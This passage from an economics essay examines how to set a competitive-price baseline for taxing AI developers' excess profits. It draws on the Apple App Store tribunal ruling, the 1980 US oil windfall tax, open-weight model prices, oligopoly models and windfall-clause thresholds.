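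On the first part of the test, Kent's accounting expert estimated that the App Store had earned more than 350% a year on its capital from 2016 to 2019. Apple objected that its products share too many costs for anyone to sensibly work out the profit on just one. The tribunal accepted that the split of costs was imprecise, but the margin was so large that only a badly wrong split would have changed the conclusion. It also refused to measure Apple's assets by its stock market value, since investors pay more for shares in a company they expect to keep overcharging.

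The tribunal then looked for prices in more competitive markets. Epic Games Store and Microsoft Store, which sell PC games, both charged 12%. Steam, the dominant store for PC games, had cut its rate to 20% for its largest sellers after Epic entered the market. The tribunal rejected Google's app store as a comparison because Google probably had market power too. That left a range of 12% to 20%. Apple's brand and service quality justified a rate towards the top, so the tribunal used what it called "informed guesswork" to narrow the range to 15% to 20% and take the midpoint, 17.5%.

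An economist working for Kent simulated competition in payments inside apps. His model implied a commission of 9.1% if Apple kept half of the market. Apple's expert ran the same model with market shares of 70% and 90%, which gave commissions of 12.16% and 21.34%. The tribunal treated these results as illustrations and again relied on a comparison. Paddle, a payment company, charged at most 10% and on average 6% to 7%. The tribunal settled on 10% to allow for Apple's brand and extra features.

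So the overcharge is £1.25 of the £3 Apple took on a £10 app, and £2 on a £10 purchase inside an app. According to the tribunal registry's summary in *Related Cases*, app makers passed half of the overcharge on to their customers, so the customers can recover only that half. *CAT rules unanimously in favour of Dr Kent against Apple's App Store*, from Hausfeld, the law firm that represented Kent, puts the customers' losses at about £1.5 billion.

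The cost evidence implied a much lower commission than the comparisons did. Kent's experts calculated that even at a 10% commission, the App Store would have earned over 100% a year on its capital. If their split of the costs was roughly right, a baseline that allowed only a normal return would have put the commission below 10%. The tribunal's higher figures leave Apple a lot of profit that a tax on rent is meant to capture.

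The Competition Appeal Tribunal could find that Apple had broken the law without settling on a competitive price, because Apple's 30% commission was far above any plausible one. It needed a figure only for damages, which English law gives judges a lot of room to estimate. In its November 2025 order refusing Apple permission to appeal, the tribunal defended its power to use informed "guesstimation". A tax office would need a figure every year for every company it charged, and would find a guess harder to defend. In Apple's case, lowering the estimated competitive commission from 20% to 12% raises the overcharge from 10% of sales to 18%.

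The figures may still change. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's order of July 2026 left the total damages to be worked out, and Apple normally won't have to pay until any appeal is over. *Apple scheduled appeal bid to challenge UK class action ruling* (Zekaria, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal will consider whether to allow an appeal, and the appeal itself if it does, at a single hearing due between the end of November 2026 and late March 2027.

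### Writing a price into the law

The US Congress avoided this kind of inquiry when it taxed oil in 1980. The government had controlled domestic oil prices since 1971 and was starting to lift the controls while world prices were very high. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*, the tax that came with decontrol was really an excise tax rather than a tax on profit. It applied to the difference between a barrel's selling price and a base price that was set by law and rose with inflation.

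The base price came from the old price controls. For most oil from existing fields, it was the highest price the controls would have allowed in May 1979, minus 21 cents, or about $12.81 on average, as Belal and Clark explain in *Windfall Profit Tax Liability for 1980*. Nobody had to estimate what the price would have been under competition. The market price depended on the OPEC cartel. American producers did not belong to it and had little control over the price, so Congress was taxing gains that came from luck.

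The average world price in 1980 was $32.37. At that price, ignoring an adjustment for state taxes, a large oil company owed 70% of $19.56, or $13.69, on a barrel from an old field. Newly discovered oil had a base price of $16.55 and a rate of 30%, so the tax was $4.75 a barrel. Congress chose lower rates for the kinds of oil whose production it thought a tax would reduce most.

The base price did not depend on what a barrel cost to produce. If a barrel from an old field cost $25, its producer made $7.37 before the tax, so a tax of $13.69 would have turned that profit into a loss. Congress therefore limited the taxable windfall to 90% of the net income from each barrel. This capped the tax on the $25 barrel at 70% of $6.63, or $4.64, so pumping it was still profitable. However, net income was calculated without deducting the return that investors wanted, so the tax could still discourage them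 from drilling new wells.

The Congressional Research Service estimates that the tax reduced American oil production by between 1.2% and 8.0% from 1980 to 1988, depending on how strongly producers are assumed to respond to prices. The tax raised $80 billion before allowing for lost income tax, against a forecast of $393 billion. By the spring of 1988, inflation had raised the base price for old fields to $19.54, while the world price averaged $13.25 that year. There was no windfall left to tax, and Congress repealed the tax in August.

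A base price would affect an AI monopolist differently, because a monopolist chooses its own price. Suppose the law charges the example developer 50% of everything above $4 per task-hour. At a price of $6, it would owe $40 billion. But it can reduce the charge by lowering its price, and its most profitable price is now $5. It would sell 50 billion task-hours, owe $25 billion and keep an accounting profit of $45 billion, compared with $40 billion at $6. The government would collect $15 billion less, but customers would pay $1 less per task-hour.

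The result depends on where the base price is relative to marginal cost. If the base price equaled the marginal cost of $2, the developer would still charge $6. If it were $1, the law would tax part of the serving cost as profit, and the developer would raise its price to $6.50. Legislators who use a base price should therefore err on the high side.

A base price for AI would also have to keep changing. Oil in 1988 was the same product as oil in 1980, but AI models improve every few months and the cost of running them falls. A base price that was sensible one year could be far above the market price the next, and the tax would then raise nothing, even from a very profitable company.

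### Open-weight models as a yardstick

One way to keep the baseline up to date is to use the market price of open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computers can run them. Several hosting companies often sell access to the same model. Because they offer an identical product and didn't have to pay for training it, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model.

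In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model called R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, and Together AI, an American host, charged about $7 for the same model. OpenAI was charging $60 for o1. If the baseline is DeepSeek's price, 96% of OpenAI's price was overcharge, compared with 88% if it is Together AI's.

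Yet OpenAI was losing money then and still is. The hosts' prices leave out most of the cost of developing a model, and OpenAI spent much of its money on development.

The example developer shows how much this omission can matter. Suppose again that it spent $300 billion of its $400 billion on research and $100 billion on data centers. The data centers cost $30 billion a year in depreciation and normal return, or 75 cents per task-hour. A host with the same equipment and serving cost would have to charge $2.75 per task-hour. The overcharge would be $3.25 per task-hour, or $130 billion over 40 billion task-hours. A return-on-capital baseline that does not count research as capital gives the same $130 billion for the same reason.

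Research costs the developer another $90 billion a year, or $2.25 per task-hour. Adding this to the hosts' price brings the counterfactual price back to $5 and the overcharge back to $40 billion. But a tax office then again has to value research and choose a required return. The hosts' prices help it measure only the cost of running the model, which was the easier part to measure.

The tax office also cannot simply use what the open-weight model cost to develop. If an imitator spent $30 billion, the allowance for research would be about 23 cents per task-hour and the overcharge would be $121 billion. Imitators can learn from the first developer's published methods, and sometimes from its model's answers, without paying for the experiments that failed. A baseline that allowed only the imitator's costs would make it more profitable to imitate a model than to develop it first.

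Apple made a similar argument, telling the tribunal that competing stores did not provide app makers with anything like its tools and technology. The tribunal was not persuaded, partly because Apple also earns a return on its investment in them by selling phones, and partly because Apple never put a value on that investment. An AI company that sells only access to its models would have a better case.

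Even the cost of running a model is hard to compare from list prices alone. A host may charge 60% less per token, but if its model needs twice as many tokens to finish a job, the job is only 20% cheaper. Two models with the same test scores may also differ in how reliably they do real work. And hosts buy from the same chip makers as everyone else, so their prices include the large margins of companies like Nvidia as a cost.

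Open-weight models also take time to match a new capability. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1 appeared. During those months, a tax office would have had no equivalent model's price to use. It could have waited for one and applied its price to the earlier period, but running costs would have fallen in the meantime. If they halved, hosts would charge about $1.38 for a task-hour that would have cost them $2.75 at the start. Using the later price would put the example developer's overcharge at $185 billion a year, more than its entire operating margin.

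The length of the delay is useful evidence because it limits how long the developer can charge a high price. At $160 billion a year, the example developer makes about $53 billion in four months. If competition then eliminated its margin for the rest of the year, the developer would fall well short of the $120 billion it needs. A tax office that looked only at the first four months would see a company charging three times its marginal cost, even though its investors were about to lose money.

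## Setting the baseline when one developer holds the capability

A tax office that waits a few months for an open-weight model to catch up eventually has another seller's price to work from. If no other developer ever builds the capability, that price never arrives. The tax office may then have to make up part of the competitive price, because there is nothing to find. The argument goes like this:

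1. The competitive price is the price that rivals would charge.
2. Only one developer can supply the product.
3. To work out the competitive price, someone therefore has to imagine rivals.
4. No fact settles how many rivals to imagine, how capable they are, how hard they compete or who paid to develop their systems.
5. The overcharge varies widely with those choices.

If this is right, anyone who sets a competitive-price baseline for a sole developer is partly choosing it rather than discovering it. The developer may still have a large excess profit, and some baselines may be much easier to defend than others.

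### How concentrated AI is

At the end of 2026, several companies can supply general-purpose AI of about the same quality. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Two weeks later, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that OpenAI was also at 174 and called the frontier a two-horse race. In December, Pejic (2026) used the same phrase in the title *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, but thought OpenAI was in trouble.

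Cheaper competitors are not far behind the leading developers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argued in August that competition had spread beyond the "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly", because open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth.

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 on this index and five equal sellers score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI prices, found that the index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to going from two equal sellers to five. The market is still highly concentrated under the 2023 American merger guidelines, which set the threshold at 1,800.

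In *Generative AI* (2026), a report commissioned by the technology trade association CCIA, the consultancy RBB Economics found that prices are falling sharply, that market leaders keep getting overtaken and that the evidence is consistent with effective competition. CCIA has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the rankings do support the claim about market leaders.

The clearest case of a sole lead is OpenAI's GPT-4. It was well ahead of every other model in September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated the first draft of *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). Anthropic briefly took first place in March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its competitors after losing its technical lead.

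Public rankings can miss a lead, though, because they leave out models that a company keeps to itself. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes an OpenAI manager who said that, before its general release, Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage and had let it move some plans forward by six months. That advantage did not last long in the rankings, since Anthropic set its record about two months later.

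### Why one developer might pull ahead

Korinek and Vipra nevertheless see good reasons to expect more concentration. The developer with the most customers can spread its training costs most thinly. The leaders have already secured much of the scarce computing power, data and talent, and users are slow to switch. Access to computing power also limits where a rival could emerge. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022.

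When Korinek and Vipra wrote, spending on computing power for leading models had been tripling every year. If that spending grows faster than the market, the market can support fewer and fewer developers. They call this "a growing force towards natural monopoly". But the market is growing too, and they could not tell whether it or spending would grow faster.

They also describe an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better AI than its competitors can use it to build the next version sooner, and may keep pulling ahead unless progress becomes too difficult. Astra's effect on OpenAI's plans is a small example. In the extreme case, a system that improves itself without human help could leave one developer with a large monopoly.

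Other forces are weaker than they were for social networks. One ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. User data helps improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra cite work by Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can benefit more from it than leading firms if each extra piece is worth much less than the last.

Many digital platforms competed for years and lost heavily before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. The recent losses at OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with the early stage of that pattern, but also with a market in which no firm ever earns much. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like the one that hit the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals.

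A company can also be the only seller of one capability in an otherwise competitive industry. Five developers might offer equally good office assistants while only one has a system that designs working drugs. A baseline for sole developers could therefore be useful even if the industry never becomes as concentrated as Korinek and Vipra fear.

### Judging substitutes at the monopoly price

Whether a developer has competitors depends on how broadly one defines the product. Nobody else sells AI like the example developer's, but people also do skilled office work, and weaker AI systems can do some of it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, stresses that findings of market power depend heavily on how the market is defined.

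Competition authorities often draw that boundary by asking whether a sole seller could profit from raising its price by about 5%. If too many customers would leave, the products they would switch to belong in the same market. This test can give badly wrong results when the price is already a monopoly price.

Economists call the mistake the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 US Supreme Court case. Du Pont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States. The court held that cellophane competed with waxed paper, foil and other flexible wrapping, and that Du Pont was not a monopolist because cellophane made up less than 20% of that larger market. Critics replied that any monopolist raises its price until customers begin to look elsewhere. Some customers would switch to waxed paper at Du Pont's price, but that did not show they would have considered it at a competitive price.

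The example developer would pass as harmless in the same way. If it raised its price by 5%, from $6 to $6.30, it would sell 37 billion task-hours and its operating margin would fall from $160 billion to $159.1 billion. Human workers and weaker models therefore seem to limit its price. But if it started at $4, the lowest price that covers all its costs, a 5% increase to $4.20 would raise its margin from $120 billion to $127.6 billion. At $4.20, its customers have no good alternative.

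To run the test properly, a tax office needs to start from a competitive price, which it can't work out until it has decided which products compete. It can instead start from a price based on costs, as in the $4 calculation, but then it has already chosen a baseline.

### Imagining the rivals

Suppose the example developer really is alone, and the tax office imagines one rival with the same product and the same serving cost of $2. To predict the price, the office also needs to assume how the two would compete. In a common model that Augustin Cournot published in 1838, each company chooses how much to sell, taking the other's sales as given.

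If the rival sells R billion task-hours and the developer sells q billion, the price is 10 − (R + q)/10, and the developer's marginal revenue is

10 − R/10 − q/5.

Setting this equal to $2 gives q = 40 − R/2. The two companies are identical, so R equals q, and each sells 26.7 billion task-hours. Together they sell 53.3 billion, at a price of $4.67. The overcharge is therefore ($6 − $4.67) × 40 billion, or $53 billion.

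With n equal sellers, the same reasoning gives

price = 2 + 8/(n + 1) dollars.

| Equal sellers, including the developer | Price | Overcharge | Operating margin of each seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $0 | $160bn |
| 2 | $4.67 | $53bn | $71bn |
| 3 | $4.00 | $80bn | $40bn |
| 4 | $3.60 | $96bn | $26bn |
| 10 | $2.73 | $131bn | $5bn |
| 25 | $2.31 | $148bn | $1bn |

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), which uses the same kind of model, points out that most of the change comes from moving from monopoly to a small oligopoly. In this example, the first two rivals add $80 billion to the overcharge, while going from ten sellers to 25 adds only $17 billion. Few people would imagine 25 companies each spending $400 billion on the same system, so the choice of baseline is among small numbers of sellers, where the overcharge is most sensitive to the number chosen.

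The tax office has to choose how the rivals compete as well as how many there are. Two companies that undercut each other whenever they can will push the price down to $2, which makes the developer's overcharge $160 billion. Korinek and Vipra thought AI pricing in 2024 was close to this. Two companies that learn to match each other's prices might both charge $6, which makes the overcharge zero. So even with one equal rival, the overcharge can be anything from zero to the developer's entire operating margin.

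The rival might also be less efficient. If it spent $4 to serve each task-hour, twice as much as the developer, Cournot's model would give a price of $5.33 and an overcharge of $27 billion. If it spent $6, it would sell nothing and the overcharge would be zero.

When a company has broken the law, a court can often narrow these choices by asking what the price would have been if the company had obeyed it. In Apple's case, that meant the price in a market with the rival stores and payment services that Apple had illegally shut out, and there were real markets to compare it with.

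A sole developer may not have broken any law. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American antitrust law allows a company to be a monopoly and charge monopoly prices unless it also behaves anticompetitively. They quote a ruling that defends the chance to charge such prices as a reward that attracts talent and encourages risk. If a developer became a monopolist just by building the best system, there is no illegal conduct to exclude when setting the baseline, so the price is still $6.

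O'Keefe and colleagues consider the windfall clause most useful when AI is a natural monopoly and antitrust law offers no remedy. A competitive price is also hardest to define in that case.

### A market with room for only one

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. The example developer's market qualifies because a second company would have to build the same system. If there were two equal sellers, each would earn an operating margin of $71 billion a year, which is $49 billion less than the $120 billion it would need to cover depreciation and its investors' return.

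They might keep competing for a while, since they have already spent the money and $71 billion is better than nothing. But neither would want to replace its system after five years, so a market with a price of $4.67 could not last.

If the imagined rivals have to pay for their own systems, none will enter. A company considering spending $400 billion would foresee the $71 billion and stay out. The developer would keep charging $6, and the overcharge would be zero because free entry would still result in its monopoly.

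The earlier argument that competition would lead to a price of $4 assumed that a rival could win the customers before spending the money to build. In 1968, Harold Demsetz described how this might happen. A government could auction the right to be the only seller to whoever promised the lowest price. Companies with the example developer's costs would bid the price down to $4. Without such an auction, or customers who sign long contracts in advance, the rival has to build first, and the developer can cut its price when the rival arrives.

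A second seller would also be wasteful here. Customers would gain $62 billion a year from the lower price, but the two companies together would be $138 billion worse off than the monopolist was, for a net loss of $76 billion a year. This calculation leaves out any improvements that rivalry would encourage, which in AI could be worth more than the duplicated spending. Still, it is odd to call the two-seller price normal when a two-seller market can't survive and would waste money if it did.

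A natural monopoly can also disappear if demand grows. If twice as many customers wanted the product at every price, each of two equal sellers would earn $142 billion, more than the $120 billion it needed. Korinek and Vipra are uncertain whether costs or markets will grow faster, so it is also uncertain how many rivals the baseline can realistically assume.

### A world without the capability

Drafters could avoid imagining rivals by comparing the present with a world in which nobody had built the system. The product would have no price in that world, but John Hicks suggested in 1940 that economists treat a missing product as if its price were just high enough that nobody buys it. For the example developer's product, that price is $10. Customers pay $6, so by this measure there is no overcharge. They are $80 billion better off, because they pay $240 billion for 40 billion task-hours that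 are worth $320 billion to them.

The 2019 version of the windfall clause measured excess profits against what a firm would have earned without a breakthrough. It relied on the same hypothetical world but would have reached the opposite result. The example developer would have earned nothing without its system, so its whole $80 billion profit would count as excess. The results differ because this method compares what the company earns rather than what customers pay, and a useful new product can make both the company and its customers better off.

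The following table puts these comparisons next to the cost-based prices.

| What the drafters imagine | Price | Overcharge | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sellers that undercut each other to serving cost | $2.00 | $160bn | What do customers pay beyond the cost of serving them? |
| Hosts that get the model for free | $2.75 | $130bn | How much does exclusive control of the model add to the price? |
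| One seller that just covers all its costs | $4.00 | $80bn | How little could customers pay if the product had to pay for itself? |
| Two equal sellers | $4.67 | $53bn | What does the lack of an equal rival cost customers? |
| The developer's average cost at its actual output | $5.00 | $40bn | How much more than they required did investors get? |
| A rival with twice the serving cost | $5.33 | $27bn | What does the lack of a weaker rival cost customers? |
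| Rivals that must build before they sell | $6.00 | $0 | Would free entry have lowered the price? |
| One such project in four fails | $6.00 | $0 | Did investors get more than they needed when they started? |
| Nobody builds the system | $10.00 | None | Did the product make customers worse off? |

The example assumes exact figures for the developer's costs and its customers' demand, so more information about the developer wouldn't help anyone choose a row. A real tax office would have to estimate these figures. Better data would improve its estimates, but it would still have to decide which comparison to make.

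When there has never been any competition, the question "What would the price have been under competition?" is incomplete because it leaves open which facts to change. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave an example of the same difficulty. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, would both have been French or both Italian? Even a biographer who knew everything about the two composers couldn't answer without knowing which one's nationality to change.

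### When the winner of a race looks rich

The rows based on what investors needed don't require imaginary rivals, but they may not be safer, because the sole developer may have had real rivals while it was building its system. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979) modeled companies racing to be first with an invention when only the first one profits, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published related models the following year. In these races, as in the open ones that Korinek and Stiglitz described, entry uses up the expected prize.

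Suppose each contestant has to spend $100 billion on research before anyone knows who will win, and only the winner spends another $300 billion. The winner then becomes the example developer. Its five years of operating margin are worth $606.5 billion at the start, discounted at 10%. Subtracting the $300 billion leaves a prize of $306.5 billion.

With three equally good contestants, each expects about $102 billion in return for its $100 billion, so all three enter. A fourth would reduce the expected return to $77 billion, so it stays out. The winner's accounts show a gain of $206.5 billion over its own costs of $400 billion. But the two losers have spent $200 billion between them, so the three contestants together have gained only $6.5 billion.

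A tax office that looked only at the winner would tax the full $206.5 billion. If contestants expected a 50% rate, the prize would shrink to about $203 billion and only two would enter. Even at 100%, one contestant would be willing to enter, because it would be certain to win and earn its required 10%.

So the developer needed almost all of its gain if there had to be three contestants, and none of it if one was enough. How many were needed depends partly on what the losers contributed. If they only repeated the winner's research, the charge would save society $100 billion for each contestant it discouraged. Loury found that such races attract too many companies, for roughly this reason. But if several attempts made success likelier or sooner, discouraging them could be a serious loss.

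AI developers are only partly in this position. The losers of a race can often use their research in other products, and only a few companies can afford to take part, so the expected prize may exceed the expected cost. Even so, a baseline that counts only the winner's spending will overstate the industry's rent. Counting the losers' spending is different from allowing for a project's chance of technical failure, since here one company fails because another succeeds.

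### What costs and regulators can settle

Costs do rule out some baselines. If sales have to cover the cost of developing the product, the price can't be below $4 and the overcharge can't exceed $80 billion, which halves the range. Requiring sales to cover development is also a choice, because a government could have paid for it instead, but the requirement is easy to defend when private investors put up the money and nobody promised to repay them.

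Much of the remaining disagreement about costs is due to missing data. The developer knows how much it spent on research, and its investors had some idea of the risk. This information exists, even though a tax office may never learn it or may get a self-serving account of it.

Regulators face a similar problem when they set prices for companies that own the only water pipes or power lines in an area. They usually do it without imagining rivals. They add up running costs, depreciation and a fair return on capital, then let the company charge enough to cover the total. For the example developer, this gives $4. In the 1944 Hope Natural Gas case, the US Supreme Court held that investors should earn about as much as they would from other investments of similar risk, and that the result mattered more than the method. Because this standard concerns what investors should earn, regulators can apply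 it without knowing what competition would have done.

Telephone regulators have used an imagined rival to set prices. After Congress opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, the Federal Communications Commission had to set the prices at which established companies would lease parts of their networks to newcomers. It based them on the cost of a hypothetical network that used the most efficient technology available but kept the switching centers where they were, though a company starting afresh might well have put them elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the method in 2002.

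This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a hypothetical competitor as a legal baseline. The commission had the legal authority to define the network, and it did so in enough detail for engineers to estimate the cost. But its choice of switching centers was a stipulation, which made prices consistent across companies. A different choice would have produced different prices.

AI would be harder to regulate in this way because a frontier research program has no list price, whereas engineers could look up the price of cables and switches. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing another rule from utility law, which requires companies to charge similar customers the same price. That may stop a developer from favoring some customers over others, but it doesn't help set the baseline, because the example developer could comply by charging everyone $6.

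### What happened after earlier breakthroughs

Past capabilities offer some evidence of what rivals do to prices. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year. But better technology would have lowered many of these prices even without competition. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Reaching that score cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, by mid-2026. Competitors may have pushed OpenAI to pass on its savings, but the savings came from cheaper ways of running AI.

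*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* tries to separate the two causes. It finds a break in the token price trend in May 2024 and interprets it as the point when competition replaced technology as the main force behind falling prices, though a statistical break can't show why a trend changed. The study also finds no clear decline in the prices of flagship models, which are the closest thing in its data to a capability that only one developer has.

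*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that even the speed of the decline depends on which price one measures. The price of the same model fell by about 10% a year, while the price of a given quality fell by about 52%. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens per task. Suppose the tax office assumed that a year of competition would have lowered the example developer's $6 price by one of these amounts.

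| Measure of past price changes | Estimated competitive price | Overcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | $5.43 | $23bn |
| Same quality | $2.89 | $124bn |
| Completed task | $6.00 | $0 |

The last measure seems the most relevant because a task-hour is a unit of completed work, although Zhu could calculate it only for a limited period. The quality measure also depends heavily on which tests are included. When Zhu excluded tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the models' ranking hardly changed, but the estimated yearly price decline changed by about two-thirds.

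With more data, economists may eventually be able to estimate how much prices usually fall after a second or third developer matches a new capability. A tax office could then apply that figure to a sole developer. But the office would be predicting prices after rivals arrive, and some capabilities may be unusual because no rival ever matches them.

### Letting the purpose choose

Most of the disagreement goes away once the drafters say what the charge is for. If it is meant to raise money or share the gains from AI, they don't need a competitive price. They need to measure the overcharge only if they want to compensate customers for the lack of competition.

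That aim is also the most ambiguous. "What customers would have saved under competition" could mean the $27 billion they would have saved with a weak rival or the $160 billion in a price war. A legislature could narrow this by saying why it considers competition normal. If it thinks customers deserve the price they would pay in a market that could last, it has to reject the price with two equal sellers, because neither would recover its costs.

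Appealing to a purpose also can't settle a disagreement between people whose purposes differ. One legislator may want to help customers while another wants to protect investment, and they may be able to agree only on a number. They could then write "one equal rival, competing as in Cournot's model" into the law. The developer would rightly complain that choosing one rival is arbitrary, but choosing two would be arbitrary too.

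## Using a fixed threshold instead of a competitive counterfactual

A legislature has to choose a number either way, so it can skip estimating what a company would earn under competition and use a fixed threshold, such as a share of world output, the company's earlier profit or a percentage of its sales. But these thresholds don't measure excess profit directly, so taxes based on them miss some companies with large excess profits and fall on some with none.

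### The Windfall Function

The best-known threshold for AI is the Windfall Function, the schedule of payments in the 2020 report on the windfall clause. O’Keefe and colleagues wanted it to meet six criteria:

1. Transparency: outsiders can easily check what a company owes.
2. Scale-sensitivity: the amount depends on the size of the world economy.
3. Adequacy: the payments are large enough to make a difference to the problems that motivate the clause.
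4. Pre-windfall commitment: a company pays small amounts before it reaches a windfall, which tests the arrangement and makes it harder to claim later that it never meant to be bound.
5. Incentive alignment: a company that earns more always keeps more.
6. Competitiveness: companies that sign can keep up with those that don't.

Their illustrative function works like an income tax. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

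| Profit as a share of GWP | In dollars, if GWP is $120 trillion | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120bn | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120bn to $1.2tn | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2tn to $12tn | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12tn | 50% |

The 1% rate is roughly what a typical Fortune 500 company gives to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the usual corporate tax rate.

The company in the cost estimate earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is forecast to be $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion of profit, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit. The average rate is well below 20% because more than half of the profit falls in the two lower brackets.

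Whether the payment is adequate depends on how much harm AI does. It is a lot of money for humanitarian purposes, but only 0.18% of that year's world output, so it could not replace the wages of a large part of the world's workers.

Tying the brackets to GWP also means that a company owes less on the same profits if AI raises world output. The $268 trillion forecast doesn't allow for transformative AI, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. If AI doubled world output to $536 trillion, the 20% bracket would start at $5.36 trillion, and the same company would owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. The clause is meant for a world in which the extra output doesn't reach most people. A smaller payment would make sense if it did, since they would need less help.

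The lower brackets have become less hypothetical since 2020. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company, Saudi Aramco, with profits above 0.1% of gross world product (GWP). Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06%. Nvidia's operating income in its latest quarter annualizes to $310 billion, or about 0.26% of a GWP of $120 trillion. If Nvidia had signed such a clause, it would owe roughly $1.9 billion a year.

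### Two definitions of a windfall

In a 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues defined a windfall as profit that could not have been earned without an AI breakthrough, but the paper sets what a company owes using the same profit brackets as the 2020 report. Profit can therefore count as a windfall under either definition without counting under the other, as these companies show. All of them except the example developer are much larger than any company today.

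| Company that has signed the clause | Windfall as profit that needed the breakthrough | Windfall as profit above 1% of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| The example developer, with $80bn from its AI system | $80bn | $0 |
| A company with $1.5tn from phones and advertising | $0 | $300bn |
| A company with $900bn from older products and $600bn from its AI system | $600bn | $300bn |

The breakthrough definition is closer to the clause's purpose of sharing the gains from AI, but it is much harder to apply. Suppose a search company used to earn $150 billion a year from advertising and now earns the same amount from an AI assistant that has replaced its search engine. If nobody had made the breakthrough, the company would still be earning $150 billion from advertising, so its windfall is zero. If a rival had made the breakthrough instead, the search business might have collapsed, and the windfall is the full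 $150 billion. The definition doesn't specify which of these counterfactuals to use, and a competitive price has the same gap when there is only one developer.

The threshold definition avoids this problem, which probably explains why the 2020 report put the number first.

### Why size is a poor measure of excess

The example developer makes a profit of $80 billion, or 0.07% of GWP, so it owes nothing under the Windfall Function, although it earns $40 billion more than its investors required. If it had recorded its past research as an expense, it would report a profit of $140 billion, or 0.12% of GWP, and would owe 1% of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion.

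A company that spent $15 trillion on data centers and power plants and earned exactly the 10% its investors required would have no excess profit. But its $1.5 trillion profit would be 1.25% of GWP, so it would owe $70.8 billion, reducing its investors' return to 9.5%. Any further data center would have to earn 12.5% to leave investors with 10%, because the function takes 20% of each extra dollar of profit and makes no allowance for extra capital.

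However, no company is close to having $15 trillion of capital, so in the near future a company that reaches the 20% bracket will almost certainly have large excess profits. The more common mistake will be missing companies like the example developer, whose monopoly is very profitable but not on the scale of the world economy. Missing them is acceptable in a clause meant only for extreme cases, but it would be a serious flaw in a tax on monopoly profit.

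### Thresholds from a company's own past

A government can also base the threshold on a company's own past profits. In October 2022, with energy prices very high after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the European Union required its members to levy a temporary "solidarity contribution" on oil, gas, coal and refining companies, or to adopt an equivalent measure. The baseline was the company's average taxable profit from 2018 to 2021, plus 20%. The contribution had to be at least 33% of any profit above that in 2022, 2023 or both.

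A refiner that had averaged €1 billion and then earned €3 billion had a baseline of €1.2 billion, so it owed €594 million on the other €1.8 billion. The rule needed no estimate of capital or of a competitive price. It suited the situation fairly well, because the companies were old, their business had hardly changed and the sudden rise in profit came mostly from luck. (The pandemic year of 2020 was one of the four, which lowered the baseline for many of them.)

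A young AI company has no past profits to use as a baseline. If a company's average profit was negative, the EU rule set it to zero. The example developer spent years building its system before it sold anything, so its whole $80 billion profit would count as excess. A 33% charge would take $26.4 billion of that, unless national tax rules let the developer deduct its earlier losses. A cloud company that had averaged $100 billion and now earned $115 billion would owe nothing, however little competition it faced. A baseline of past profits therefore favors established companies over new ones, as it did when American companies could choose it during the Second World War.

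Britain's windfall tax of 1997 avoided this problem by starting from a sale price. The new Labour government argued that its predecessors had sold the electricity, water, telephone and other public utilities too cheaply. It charged each company once:

tax = 23% × (9 × average yearly profit − value when privatised).

The average was of annual profits after corporate tax, over up to four years following privatisation. Multiplying this average by nine gave a rough estimate of what the company should have sold for, because nine was about the lowest price-to-earnings ratio in the industries concerned. A company that sold for £1 billion and then earned £200 million a year should, on this view, have sold for £1.8 billion. It owed 23% of the £800 million difference, or £184 million. The tax raised about £5.2 billion.

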